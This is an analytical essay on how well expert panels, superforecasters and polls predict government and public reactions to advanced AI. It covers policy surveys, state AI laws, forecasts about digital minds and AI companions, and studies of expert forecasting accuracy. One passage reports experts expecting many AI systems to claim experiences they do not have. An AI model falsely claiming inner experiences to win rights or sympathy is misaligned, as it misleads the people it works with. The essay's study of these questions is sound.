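LEAP's next survey ran from June 16 to July 7, after the order on Anthropic's models, but it was about the possible benefits of AI, such as longer lives and faster economic growth. The highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* include no forecast of government action, so they don't show how much June's events changed panelists' minds.

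### Six policies for the US economy

Karger and colleagues asked about economic policy. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. About 3% of the 4,866 experts they invited completed it. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts, about half from AI companies and half from policy organizations. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

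The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those the researchers had invited. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Just 35% were from North America, although the policy questions were about the United States. When Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and continent, the main results changed little. They contacted experts whose answers looked inconsistent. If an expert's overall forecast for an economic outcome lay outside the range of their forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and the expert didn't revise it, the researchers dropped that expert's forecasts for that outcome.

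The survey described six policies, each of which came with detailed terms:

- *Retraining support* would pay up to $25,000 a year, for up to two years, to retrain people who leave jobs in industries at high risk of automation. A 0.5% payroll tax would fund it.
- *Modernized unemployment insurance* would pay workers who lose jobs in those industries 75% of their previous salary for up to 18 months.
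- *Universal basic income* would give every adult citizen $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% value-added tax.
- *A Manhattan Project for AI* would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure, funded by a 0.7% value-added tax.
- *A compute tax* would charge heavy users of electricity for AI $50 per megawatt-hour above a threshold, and the government would send the money to consumers.
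- *A job guarantee* would offer any adult a federally funded job at $15 an hour or more, funded by a 0.5% value-added tax.

Respondents said whether they supported each policy. They also estimated the probability that the US would adopt it, or a policy that a panel of economists considered similar, by the end of 2026. The table gives the share of economists in favor and each group's median probability.

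| Policy | Economists in favor | Economists' probability | AI experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Public's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | 71.8% | 10% | 11.3% | 3.5% | 20% |
| Unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 10% | 10% | 1% | 15% |
| Manhattan Project for AI | 55.8% | 15% | 20% | 5% | 23% |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 5% |
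| Compute tax | 30.5% | 6.6% | 9.5% | 1% | 15% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0% | 10% |

The economists liked retraining best but thought the Manhattan Project was more likely. The superforecasters also gave the Manhattan Project their highest probability, although only 21.1% of them supported it. Both groups seem to have separated what they wanted from what they expected. For every policy, the superforecasters gave the lowest probability and the public gave the highest.

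Respondents also estimated each policy's effect on economic growth and on labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The instructions were to consider each policy in isolation and ignore the political conditions under which it might pass. The questions were therefore about what a policy would cause, not what could be inferred from its adoption. The AI Pathways workshop's questions left this distinction unclear.

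The economists' support for policies often didn't match the effects they predicted. Their median forecast was that a job guarantee would raise participation in 2030 by one percentage point, more than any other policy, yet it was the policy they supported least. They expected better unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or participation, but most still wanted it. Karger and colleagues conclude that broader economic and social considerations shaped the economists' preferences more than growth and participation did.

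The probabilities cover less than a year after the survey closed, so they are weak evidence of how respondents expect the government to react to much more capable AI. Many respondents in every group thought that rapid progress would make these policies more likely in the long term, and some thought it would make a basic income inevitable. Others suggested that Congress would do little soon because AI had not yet caused enough disruption. Someone with that view could give a basic income a 0.4% chance by the end of 2026 and a high chance by 2040 without contradiction.

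The deadline is December 31, 2026. The US has no national value-added tax, so Congress is unlikely to copy the proposals exactly. The economists who judge the results may find it hard to decide, for example, whether an executive order that moved existing research money into a large AI program is similar enough to a Manhattan Project. The order would have much the same purpose but no new tax and perhaps a small fraction of the spending.

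The most prominent federal actions on AI in 2026 came from the White House and the Commerce Department and concerned security. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June, the Great American AI Act. According to the Center for AI Safety, the bill proposes independent audits of leading AI developers and would override local laws on AI development. It does not resemble any of the six policies.

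### The laws that did pass

US states have been more active than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires leading AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on the largest developers from January 1, 2027. An Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

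These laws are a substantial government response to AI, but they don't count toward LEAP's question because they regulate how companies manage risk rather than block a release. A panel could correctly forecast that no government will restrict a release for years and still give readers the false impression that governments will do nothing.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since July postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties are in a different part of the act from Article 93, but the delay shows the risk of basing forecasts on dates in legislation, which legislators can change.

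In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. President Trump can still veto its bills. The forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected expire a few days before the new Congress meets, so we can't use them to judge whether respondents understood how a change of party would affect AI policy.

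Some older forecasts about AI policy can also now be checked. The AI Pathways workshop put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% after a "moderate AI catastrophe" and 10% otherwise. The US imposed no such limits, so the Brier score is 0.09 if a moderate catastrophe happened and 0.01 if it didn't. The workshop's threshold for a moderate catastrophe was so low that people could disagree about whether one happened.

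The experts in the 2024 European policy Delphi thought severe restrictions on more capable models slightly unlikely. Two years later the US restricted two of the world's most capable models for 18 days, though that may not count as severe.

### How much can one outcome show?

One new law could reverse the ranking of the groups that Karger and colleagues surveyed. The table shows the average Brier score of each group's six median probabilities in two cases. A lower score means more accurate forecasts.

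| Group | No policy adopted | Only retraining adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.008 | 0.141 |
| AI experts | 0.012 | 0.141 |
| Superforecasters | 0.001 | 0.156 |
| Public | 0.025 | 0.125 |

If the US adopts none of the policies, the superforecasters will score best and the public worst. If it adopts only retraining support, those two groups will swap places. The first outcome is much more likely, but it would not prove that the superforecasters understand Congress, because someone who knew nothing about politics could get a perfect score by answering 0% to every question. To tell skill from a habit of giving low numbers, we need questions that include some policies that pass.

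LEAP's question about releases has a similar limitation. A single restriction in the next two years would settle all three of the median expert's forecasts (25%, 50% and 75%).

Suppose the institute decides that the limits on GPT-5.6 count as a restriction. The restriction would then have come 16 days after the survey closed. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a restriction by the end of 2028, which, spread evenly over the period, is about 0.4% for the first 16 days. Any particular 16 days would have had a low probability, so we have to compare this forecast with others. A 75% forecast, spread in the same way, would have given those days about 1.3%, three times as much. If we had thought the two forecasts equally credible beforehand, we should now favor the higher one by three to one.

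One outcome can count more heavily against a very confident forecast. If a panelist gave the event a 2% chance by 2028 and it happened by then, the outcome would favor the median expert's forecast over the panelist's by more than twelve to one.

A second outcome that also favored the bolder forecaster by three to one would raise the odds to nine to one, but only if it were independent of the first. The two interventions of June 2026 were not independent, because the same administration made both within two weeks of each other, and both were responses to the fear that people would use the models for hacking.

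## What have panels forecast about the public?

Panels have forecast what ordinary people will believe about AI, how they will use it and how much they will worry about it. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Eighteen participants studied digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, seven were professional forecasters, and four claimed no specific expertise.

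People who believe a superintelligent system is conscious may object to shutting it down or keeping it under human control.

For the questions about the public, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created in or before 2040. They then described the world ten years after its creation. "Citizens" meant human adults in countries where digital minds exist. These are their answers:

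| Question | Median | Width of the interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| What share of citizens will believe that digital minds exist? | 60% | 27.5 points |
| What share will favor basic protection from harm for them? | 50% | 33.5 points |
| What share will also favor civil rights for them, such as self-ownership? | 30% | 25 points |
| How likely are digital minds' rights to become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics? | 37.5% | 58.8 points |

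Only 50 or 51 of the 67 participants answered each of these questions. The answers are also conditional on a future that the typical participant thought less likely than not, since the median estimate of the chance that any digital mind would exist by 2040 was 40%.

The first three answers are shares of the population, not probabilities. If only believers favored protection, the medians would imply that about five in six believers want it and about half also want civil rights. Of the participants, 10% expected a majority to support civil rights.

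The experts disagreed most about politics, but part of the spread may come from the question's cutoff, which can turn a small difference in expectations into a large difference in probability. For example, an expert who expects AI rights to rank fourth among contentious issues might give a 65% chance of a top-five place, while one who expects them to rank sixth might give 35%.

### The experts' reasons

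Several arguments depend on what AI systems will say about themselves. Experts who expected widespread belief pointed out that digital minds, unlike animals, could argue their case in human language. They also thought that people with AI friends or romantic partners would tend to see them as conscious. On the other side, experts argued that companies would train their systems not to claim experiences, because such claims might alarm customers or attract regulators.

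The median participant gave an 88% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would persistently claim to have good or bad experiences, and a 70% chance that at least that many would demand civil rights. Both forecasts could be right even if companies silenced nearly all digital minds, because there might be millions of them. Such claims may not persuade people, since the median participant also expected 14% of AI systems built for conversation to claim experiences they don't have.

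Other reasons for doubt had less to do with the technology. Some people will reject the idea on religious grounds or because they think only living things can feel. Others will have a financial interest in rejecting it. Participants noted that societies have often ignored the suffering of animals and oppressed people when it was costly to acknowledge. This financial interest also explains why many participants expected less support for civil rights than for protection from harm. A ban on cruelty might cost an AI system's owner little, but letting the system own itself would end the owner's control.

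Participants disagreed about whether the issue would reach the top of US politics. Some compared it to the civil rights movement and feminism, which were both fiercely contested. Others thought wars, job losses and the usual political disputes would crowd it out. One suggestion was that left-wing activists might eventually take up the cause but would hesitate at first because they associate digital minds with the technology industry.

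Caviola and Saad list every consideration that at least one participant raised but don't report how many raised each one, so we can't tell which reasons produced the medians.

### Did the experts know what others think?

Participants also predicted the median answer of their own expert group, and their pay depended partly on how close they came. These are the results for the share of citizens who will believe in digital minds:

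| Group | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 46.6% | 55% |
| AI research and policy experts | 53.9% | 57.5% |
| Forecasters | 57.5% | 64% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 61.7% | 66% |

All four groups guessed too low, but only by 4 to 8 points, and chance could explain each gap. The AI research and policy experts did much worse at predicting their own group's view of the technology. They guessed their colleagues would give a 32% chance of digital minds by 2040, but the actual median was 50%.

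Someone can know their colleagues' opinions well and still be wrong about the public. Participants who predicted their peers accurately didn't differ reliably from other participants in their views on the survey's other questions. Caviola and Saad add that accurate predictions may only reflect a good guess about who else was taking the survey.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* provides a more direct test of whether experts understand the public. AI researchers and members of the US public guessed what probability the public would give to conscious AI existing by 2034. The researchers' average guess was 53% and the public's was 44%, while the public's own median forecast was 30%. Both groups seem to have overestimated how strongly the public expects conscious AI, and the researchers were further off, though comparing average guesses with a median is imprecise.

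Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. Most participants had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or the online forum LessWrong. In their later commentary, Saad gives about a 60% chance that digital minds are possible at all, while the median participant gave 90%.

This could bias forecasts about the public in either direction. People who care about digital minds might assume others will come to agree with them, or they might be used to indifference and expect more of it. Of the four groups, the digital minds researchers had the lowest median forecast for public belief, which is weak evidence against the first possibility. Participants also expected the typical citizen to greatly underestimate how much digital minds can be helped or harmed.

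### AI companions

The Forecasting Research Institute has used its LEAP panel to forecast a more ordinary reaction, the share of US adults who will say they use AI for companionship at least once a day. In a July 2025 poll, the figure was 6%. Murphy and colleagues report these forecasts from the experts:

| Year | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8% to 15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 11% to 25% |
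| 2040 | 30% | 16% to 40% |

The median member of the public expected only 20% of adults to use AI companions in 2040, while a tenth of the experts expected more than 60%. Experts with high forecasts cited loneliness, the spread of AI assistants into cars and glasses, and heavier use among teenagers, who will be adults by 2040. One compared AI companions to Facebook, which about half of US adults used daily by 2021. An expert with a low forecast compared them to therapy and expected use to level off at about a quarter of adults. Another thought that suicides possibly linked to AI companions would reduce trust and lead to regulation, so that expert's forecast of public use depended on a forecast of government action.

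Since then, pollsters have reported very different levels of use because they define companionship differently. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie, 2026), a report from Elon University, counted people as companion users if they used AI for any of several purposes, including romantic chat, personal advice and entertainment. By that definition, 27% were companion users in May 2026. Shimabukuro (2026) objects that asking a chatbot for a funny poem about a cat isn't companionship, and contrasts the 27% with a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, in which 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

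Questions about special-purpose apps have a different problem, because respondents may count general chatbots as such apps. In a survey of 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Only 5% had used a product designed for companionship, and most had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yet in a May poll for Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% of US adults said they had used a companion app at least once, and 8.4% called themselves frequent users. Use may really differ between the two countries, but some of the Americans were probably counting ChatGPT as a companion app.

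LEAP's forecast of 10% for 2027 could look too high or too low depending on which poll the institute uses to score it. The fairest test would be for the pollster behind the 6% figure to repeat the same question. General use of chatbots is rising quickly. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults had used one, up from 33% in 2024.

### Public concern

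The organization AI Digest runs a yearly survey in which anyone can forecast AI progress. For 2025, it asked participants to forecast what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year. The figure was about 0.4% when the survey began. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyze the results, the median forecast was 2% and the outcome was about 0.6%.

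The forecasters expected the share of Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem to grow about fivefold, but it grew by about half. They underestimated AI revenue, expecting the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. The unexpectedly high spending on AI didn't lead many more Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem.

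Most of the 421 forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. People with these views might expect others to become alarmed soon. Some forecasters who gave answers above 5% reasoned this way, citing job losses and growing worries about safety. But Epoch AI suspects that many people chose a small round number such as 1% or 2%.

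Their stated uncertainty was more reasonable. Of the 111 people who gave a valid range they were 80% sure contained the answer, 73% gave one that did, compared with 58% on the revenue question. The latest estimate on Metaculus, where people could forecast the same outcome, was 1.15%, which is closer but still almost twice the true figure.

### Themes without numbers

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts to write freely about how life will have changed by 2040 and what people are most likely to gain and lose. The center sorted the 166 responses into five themes. One is that AI could greatly weaken human abilities, and another is that societies must restructure or replace long-established institutions.

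Nobody can score these answers for accuracy. Some respondents warned that mass unemployment and deepening inequality might lead to violence, but they didn't have to say how much, where or how soon. The center uses phrases such as "a large share" to describe how common each view was. It also mixes predictions with advice, such as the claim that societies must restructure their institutions. Its newer report, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), does the same. The subtitle combines a call for radical change with a warning that AI will be much more influential within ten years.

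Open answers are still useful for finding possibilities that nobody thought to ask about. An organizer could turn the warning about violence into a question with resolution criteria, such as whether at least 100,000 people in one country will join a protest against AI-related job losses by 2035. A panel could then give probabilities that someone could eventually check.

### Does it work better to ask the public?

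Researchers could also poll the public directly. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AIMS survey, which questioned about 3,500 US adults in three rounds, one in 2021 and two in 2023. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, and 71% supported regulation to slow AI development. Far more people thought AI was developing too fast (49%) than too slowly (2.5%). Support for a six-month pause on some AI development was 69% when the question presented the arguments for it and 66% when it was written from the critics' point of view.

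Polls are better than panels for measuring current opinion. Before the 2021 survey, forecasters from an online platform predicted its results. Their median forecast was that 24.4% of Americans would support a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel happiness or suffering. The actual figure was 57.7%. The forecast was off by 33 points for current opinion, so there is little reason to trust similar forecasts of opinion in 2050 to within 30 points.

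We can also use the AIMS results to check how much Caviola and Saad's panel adds to a poll. In 2023, 57.5% of Americans supported welfare standards for sentient AIs, and 42.9% supported them for AIs in general. For legal rights, the figures were 37.7% and 26.8%. Suppose that 60% of people come to believe in digital minds, as the median expert expected, and that they answer as Americans did about sentient AIs. Suppose the other 40% answer as Americans did about AIs in general. Then:

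- Support for welfare standards would be 0.6 × 57.5 + 0.4 × 42.9 = 52%.
- Support for legal rights would be 0.6 × 37.7 + 0.4 × 26.8 = 33%.

The experts' median forecasts were 50% for protection from harm and 30% for civil rights. Combining an existing poll with the panel's estimate that 60% will believe gives almost the same answers, which suggests that this estimate is the panel's main contribution. The match could be luck, though, since the questions differ and the experts weren't forecasting for the US alone.

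There is polling evidence against the 60% forecast. Caviola and Saad cite a 2025 study by Ladak and Caviola in which about 25% of people thought AI could one day have real feelings, 44% thought it impossible and 31% were unsure. The researchers then asked people to imagine that all the relevant experts thought some very humanlike systems were definitely conscious. Most still doubted that the systems would have much subjective experience. If people would resist even a unanimous expert view, 60% looks high, although someone who thinks a system has a little experience would still count as a believer.

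In the 2023 AIMS survey, 19% of Americans thought some AI systems were already sentient, and 39% weren't sure. If most of the unsure were persuaded, the share who believe this could approach 60%. Polls can measure how many people are undecided, but someone still has to forecast what those people will come to believe.

More recently, *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026) found that US adults see both risks and benefits in AI, and that the issue isn't polarized. If a major party made AI restrictions part of its platform, many voters might adopt their party's position, which would make earlier polls a poor guide to their views.

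### What people say and what they do

People who answer a poll about superintelligence, like panelists reading a scenario, may imagine very different things. Among Americans who expected these systems, the median forecast in 2023 was two years for artificial general intelligence and five for superintelligence. Some of those people were probably picturing a better chatbot. Their support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI may not predict how they would react to a system that could run a company or design a weapon.

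Respondents can also support a ban in a survey without giving up a product they rely on or a medical treatment that the banned system might have discovered. Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report*, based on a December 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, found that nearly two-thirds used AI in daily life and that distrust and anxiety about it remained common, so many people evidently use AI without trusting it.

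People may also agree that something is important without thinking about it often. In a 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, 72% of Americans said the safety of AI was one of the most important issues in the world. Two years later, only about 0.6% named technology when they had to choose the country's most important problem. Depending on which figure they saw, politicians might expect voters to punish inaction or might ignore the subject.

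Stated intentions are even less reliable. In the AIMS survey, 36% of Americans said they would consider joining a public demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs. That equates to more than 90 million people, far more than are likely to demonstrate.

The best-known evidence from an earlier technology is the privacy paradox, which Anthis and colleagues describe, in which people report serious worries about their online privacy but do little to protect it. A participant in Caviola and Saad's survey gave the similar example of people who condemn the conditions on factory farms but keep buying the meat. If the public treats digital minds the same way, half of citizens could favor protecting them while very few stop using products that harm them.

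But both examples concern what people do as consumers, and voters may act differently. Anthis and colleagues point out that many people vote for mandatory recycling even though few recycled before it was required. A person may want a rule that binds everyone and still see no point in acting alone. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could therefore sincerely vote to ban superintelligence, and a poll might predict that vote better than it predicts their purchases.

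The evidence is limited to a few examples. The privacy findings are about products people already used, so they don't show how well opinions about a technology predict behavior once it arrives. To find out, researchers would need to poll people about a specific future AI product, such as a household robot or an AI judge, and then track what the same people do after it becomes available.

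## How accurate have experts been about politics and social change?

No one can score forecasts of the response to superintelligence yet, but researchers have scored many thousands of expert forecasts about elections, wars, public attitudes and disputes. The scores mean little without a comparison, because anyone can do well on easy questions. Researchers usually compare experts with non-experts, with random guessing, or with a simple rule, such as predicting that nothing will change or using the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past.

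The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test and reported it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost 20 years he collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

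The experts did better than random guessing and better than undergraduates, but good statistical models beat even the best experts. On questions in their own field, they struggled to beat experts from other fields. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) adds that the experts had trouble beating base rates when forecasting economic indicators and changes of leader or policy.

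Most response forecasts are about changes in policy. A forecaster who relies on the base rate looks up how often governments adopt a certain kind of law and gives that probability every time. Someone who knows the politics should do better by giving high probabilities to the laws that will pass, but Tetlock's experts often couldn't.

Tetlock found that forecasting accuracy varied more with style of thinking than with level of expertise. "Foxes", who combine many ideas and change their minds readily, forecast more accurately than "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory. A panel on superintelligence that recruits people because they are famous for a strong thesis may end up with many hedgehogs.

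### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Most of Tetlock's questions covered one to five years. He also ran two small exercises with longer horizons, which he and his colleagues could finally score in 2022. In 1988 he asked 13 people, four of them specialists, how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people, 11 of them specialists, almost the same questions and added 40 about secession and border changes.

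The specialists forecast nuclear weapons more accurately than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). They also beat a rule that always gave the true base rate, which no one could have known in advance. On borders, expertise made no detectable difference: the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. Errors about borders grew with time about 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

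The nuclear result is the best evidence that experts can foresee anything political 25 years ahead, but it depends on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb, and disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had happened. The researchers had also chosen subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. The participants rushed through the nuclear questions in about an hour and couldn't choose a probability between 0% and 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

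Studies have also repeatedly found that people underestimate how quickly risk accumulates over repeated periods, so they can easily misjudge the chance of an event over a long horizon. Suppose a panelist gives a ban on superintelligence a 10% chance in the next five years and about the same chance in each later five-year period. If the periods are independent, the chance of a ban within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, but the panelist might well say 15%. Organizers can catch this error by asking for the probability of a ban by several different dates and comparing the answers.

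Early Delphi studies are also old enough to check, but they are less useful as tests of expert accuracy. Panels like Gordon and Helmer's in 1964 mostly gave the year by which they thought an event had a 50% chance of happening. If the event hasn't happened by that year, that is only weak evidence against the panel, because it also gave a 50% chance that the event would happen later or never.

### Training, teams and selection

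From 2011 to 2015, the research agency of the US intelligence community funded tournaments to learn how to improve geopolitical forecasts. One reason was that officials rarely used numbers to express how likely something was. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes how, in 1961, a military review gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible meant "not too good", but President Kennedy allegedly thought the phrase meant better odds than that.

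Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the group that won. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that three measures improved forecasts: training people to think in probabilities, letting them work in teams, and putting the most accurate forecasters together ("tracking"). According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015), an hour of training improved accuracy by about 10%, and in the first year teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. The top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, became about 50% more accurate once they worked in teams with each other.

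About 70% of the forecasters in the tournament's top 2% stayed there the following year. If their success had been mostly luck, almost all of them would have dropped out. Forecasters in the tournament were also well calibrated, overconfident by only about three percentage points on average.

These results persuaded organizers to include superforecasters in AI panels. But most of the tournament's questions resolved within a year, and forecasters could update their answers whenever news came in. They learned from hundreds of outcomes. A superforecaster who estimates the chance of a global ban by 2050 gets no such feedback and can't make the frequent small updates that worked in the tournament.

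### Public attitudes

Wars and elections would be only part of the response to superintelligence. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested forecasts of trends such as life satisfaction, political polarization, support for the main US parties, and racial and gender bias. In 2020, 86 teams of researchers received past data on these trends and forecast their monthly values for the next year. Six months later, 120 teams made forecasts in a second round using newer data.

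On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as the historical mean or a straight line through past data. They were also no more accurate than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. The more accurate teams had expertise in the subject they were forecasting, worked across disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data.

Attitudes usually change little in a year, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. The result is weaker evidence about sudden shifts, such as the one superintelligence might cause, because a trend line would miss those too. It does show that a social science degree isn't enough for accurate forecasting. A panel on public reactions should include people who study opinion about technology, and its organizers should show panelists the existing polls before they answer.

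### Political scientists and threats to democracy

Experts may also overestimate how likely dramatic events are. Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor US democracy, regularly asks political scientists how likely certain harmful events are. Little scored 69 of these forecasts in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, with an average of 254 experts answering each one. The experts gave the events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% of them happened. When an expert thought an event was more than 90% likely, it happened only 61% of the time.

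The experts' individual Brier scores averaged 0.20, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50% every time. Taking the median of their forecasts for each event improved the score to 0.17. That isn't impressive, because someone who knew the base rate in advance and answered 22% for every event would also have scored about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78).

However, the median forecasts were good at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, and 13 of the 16 events above 75% did. Little therefore estimated how often events at each level occurred and adjusted the medians to match, which improved the score to 0.10. The adjustment lowered a median of 70% to 41%, for example, and one of 50% to 14%. He appears to have tested the adjustment on the same events he used to make it, so it will probably do worse on new ones.

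Specialists in American politics were less pessimistic and more accurate than other political scientists. Experts with the lowest opinion of US democracy did barely better than chance. The experts' worries seem to have affected their forecasts, but the data can't prove this because Bright Line Watch asked about very few neutral or positive events. The experts may instead overestimate the chance of any dramatic event. If so, they would overestimate the chance of both AI disasters and sensible new AI laws, whereas experts influenced by worry would overestimate the chance of disasters but perhaps not of sensible laws.

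### Predicting decisions in conflicts

A government responding to superintelligence will deal with companies, rival states and its own voters, who all want different things. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, ran the closest tests of forecasts about such situations. They described real disputes in no more than two pages each, disguised them where necessary, and asked people to choose the actual outcome from three to six options.

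In one dispute, two neighboring countries had moved troops to their border, and one threatened to bomb the other's new dam unless it released more water. In another, artists occupied a major gallery and demanded money from the government. The rest were mainly about pay, takeovers and business deals. These are the results for eight disputes:

| Who made the forecast | Number of forecasts | Correct |
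|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 28% |
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students using their own judgment | 357 | 32% |
| Experts using their own judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| People playing the parties' roles | 105 | 62% |

The figures for the game theorists, students and role-players come from *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004). In another comparison, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) found that experts were little better than novices. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, notes that other experts had expected the opposite.

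#### Structured analogies

People often compare a new situation with an old one, but tend to stop at the first comparison that supports what they already think. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, designed a procedure to prevent this:

1. The organizer describes the situation and lists the possible outcomes.
2. Each expert names as many similar past cases as they can.
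3. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and notes which outcome on the list best matches how the case ended.
4. The organizer takes the outcome of the most similar case as that expert's forecast.

Suppose the question is whether a government will license AI developers. An expert might rate the licensing of nuclear plants 6 and the light regulation of the early internet 4. The organizer would record a forecast of licensing even if the expert doubted it.

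This last step helped. In 22 cases, experts made forecasts that contradicted their own analogies, and only 25% of those were correct, while following the analogies would have been correct 45% of the time. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had personal experience of the closest one were correct 60% of the time, though that figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Neither long experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with colleagues helped.

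#### Role-play

In a role-play, the organizer assigns each participant the role of someone in the dispute. The participants then meet and negotiate, and their decision serves as a forecast. Most of the participants were students with no special knowledge.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, describes a royalty negotiation between a publisher and an academic society. People using their own judgment put the chance that the contract would be canceled at 12%. It was canceled in 42% of role-plays and in the actual negotiation.

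Experts who imagine the other side's position still forecast poorly. In Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking* (2011), participants thought through what each party would do but didn't act it out. Experts were correct 31% of the time and novices 33%, again close to chance, while interacting role-players were correct 60% of the time. Perhaps the outcome depends on a chain of offers, refusals and misunderstandings too long to work out in one's head. Members of a panel on AI use the same unsuccessful method when they try to imagine how Washington would respond to Beijing.

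#### How strong is the evidence?

With only eight disputes, one can make a large difference. In the water dispute, 92% of the forecasts from analogies were correct, compared with 50% of the experts' unaided forecasts. Without that dispute, the advantage of analogies falls from 14 percentage points to about 10 (39% against 29%). The role-play result depends less on any single dispute. In an earlier set of six disputes, Armstrong left out one that didn't involve interacting parties, then removed the others one at a time. Role-play forecasts stayed between 56% and 69% correct, and game theorists' forecasts between 22% and 33%.

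Green and Armstrong also chose the disputes themselves. If they had picked ones with surprising outcomes, unaided judgment would have looked worse than it is. Armstrong found that role-play helped about equally in disputes that unaided judges found hard and ones they found easy. But this result can't show that the disputes are typical of conflicts in general. Few of them resemble an international crisis, and none involves a new technology that frightens the public.

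Armstrong wasn't a neutral judge either. He arranged for a journal to accept Green's first paper before the reviewers had seen it, because he expected them to reject an unwelcome result, and he later became Green's co-author. Green's second test reused five of the earlier disputes. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015) tested structured analogies on forecasts of the impact of unusual events. Analogies improved accuracy by only about 8% over unaided judgment, while Delphi improved it by 27% and group discussion by 54%. These results support using structured methods but contradict the finding that discussion doesn't help.

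We should be fairly confident that unaided experts predict decisions in conflicts poorly, since Tetlock reached a similar finding. There is moderate evidence that role-play predicts them better, and weaker evidence that using analogies does.

### What does this mean for AI war games?

Governments and think tanks run war games in which officials and experts act out an AI crisis. These games resemble Green's role-plays, a method the armed forces have long used. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool*, senior US officers role-played a strategy of bombing North Vietnam during the Vietnam War. The game suggested that not bombing would work better than either limited or full-scale bombing, but the administration ignored this result.

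One war game may be enough to train people or expose weaknesses in a plan, which is what organizers usually want, but a forecast needs more than one. Green had about 13 role-plays for each dispute and could see how often each ending occurred. Suppose an AI war game has two possible endings, a ban or no ban, and matches reality 62% of the time. If a planner thought a ban had a 50% chance, a single game ending in a ban should raise that estimate only to 62%.

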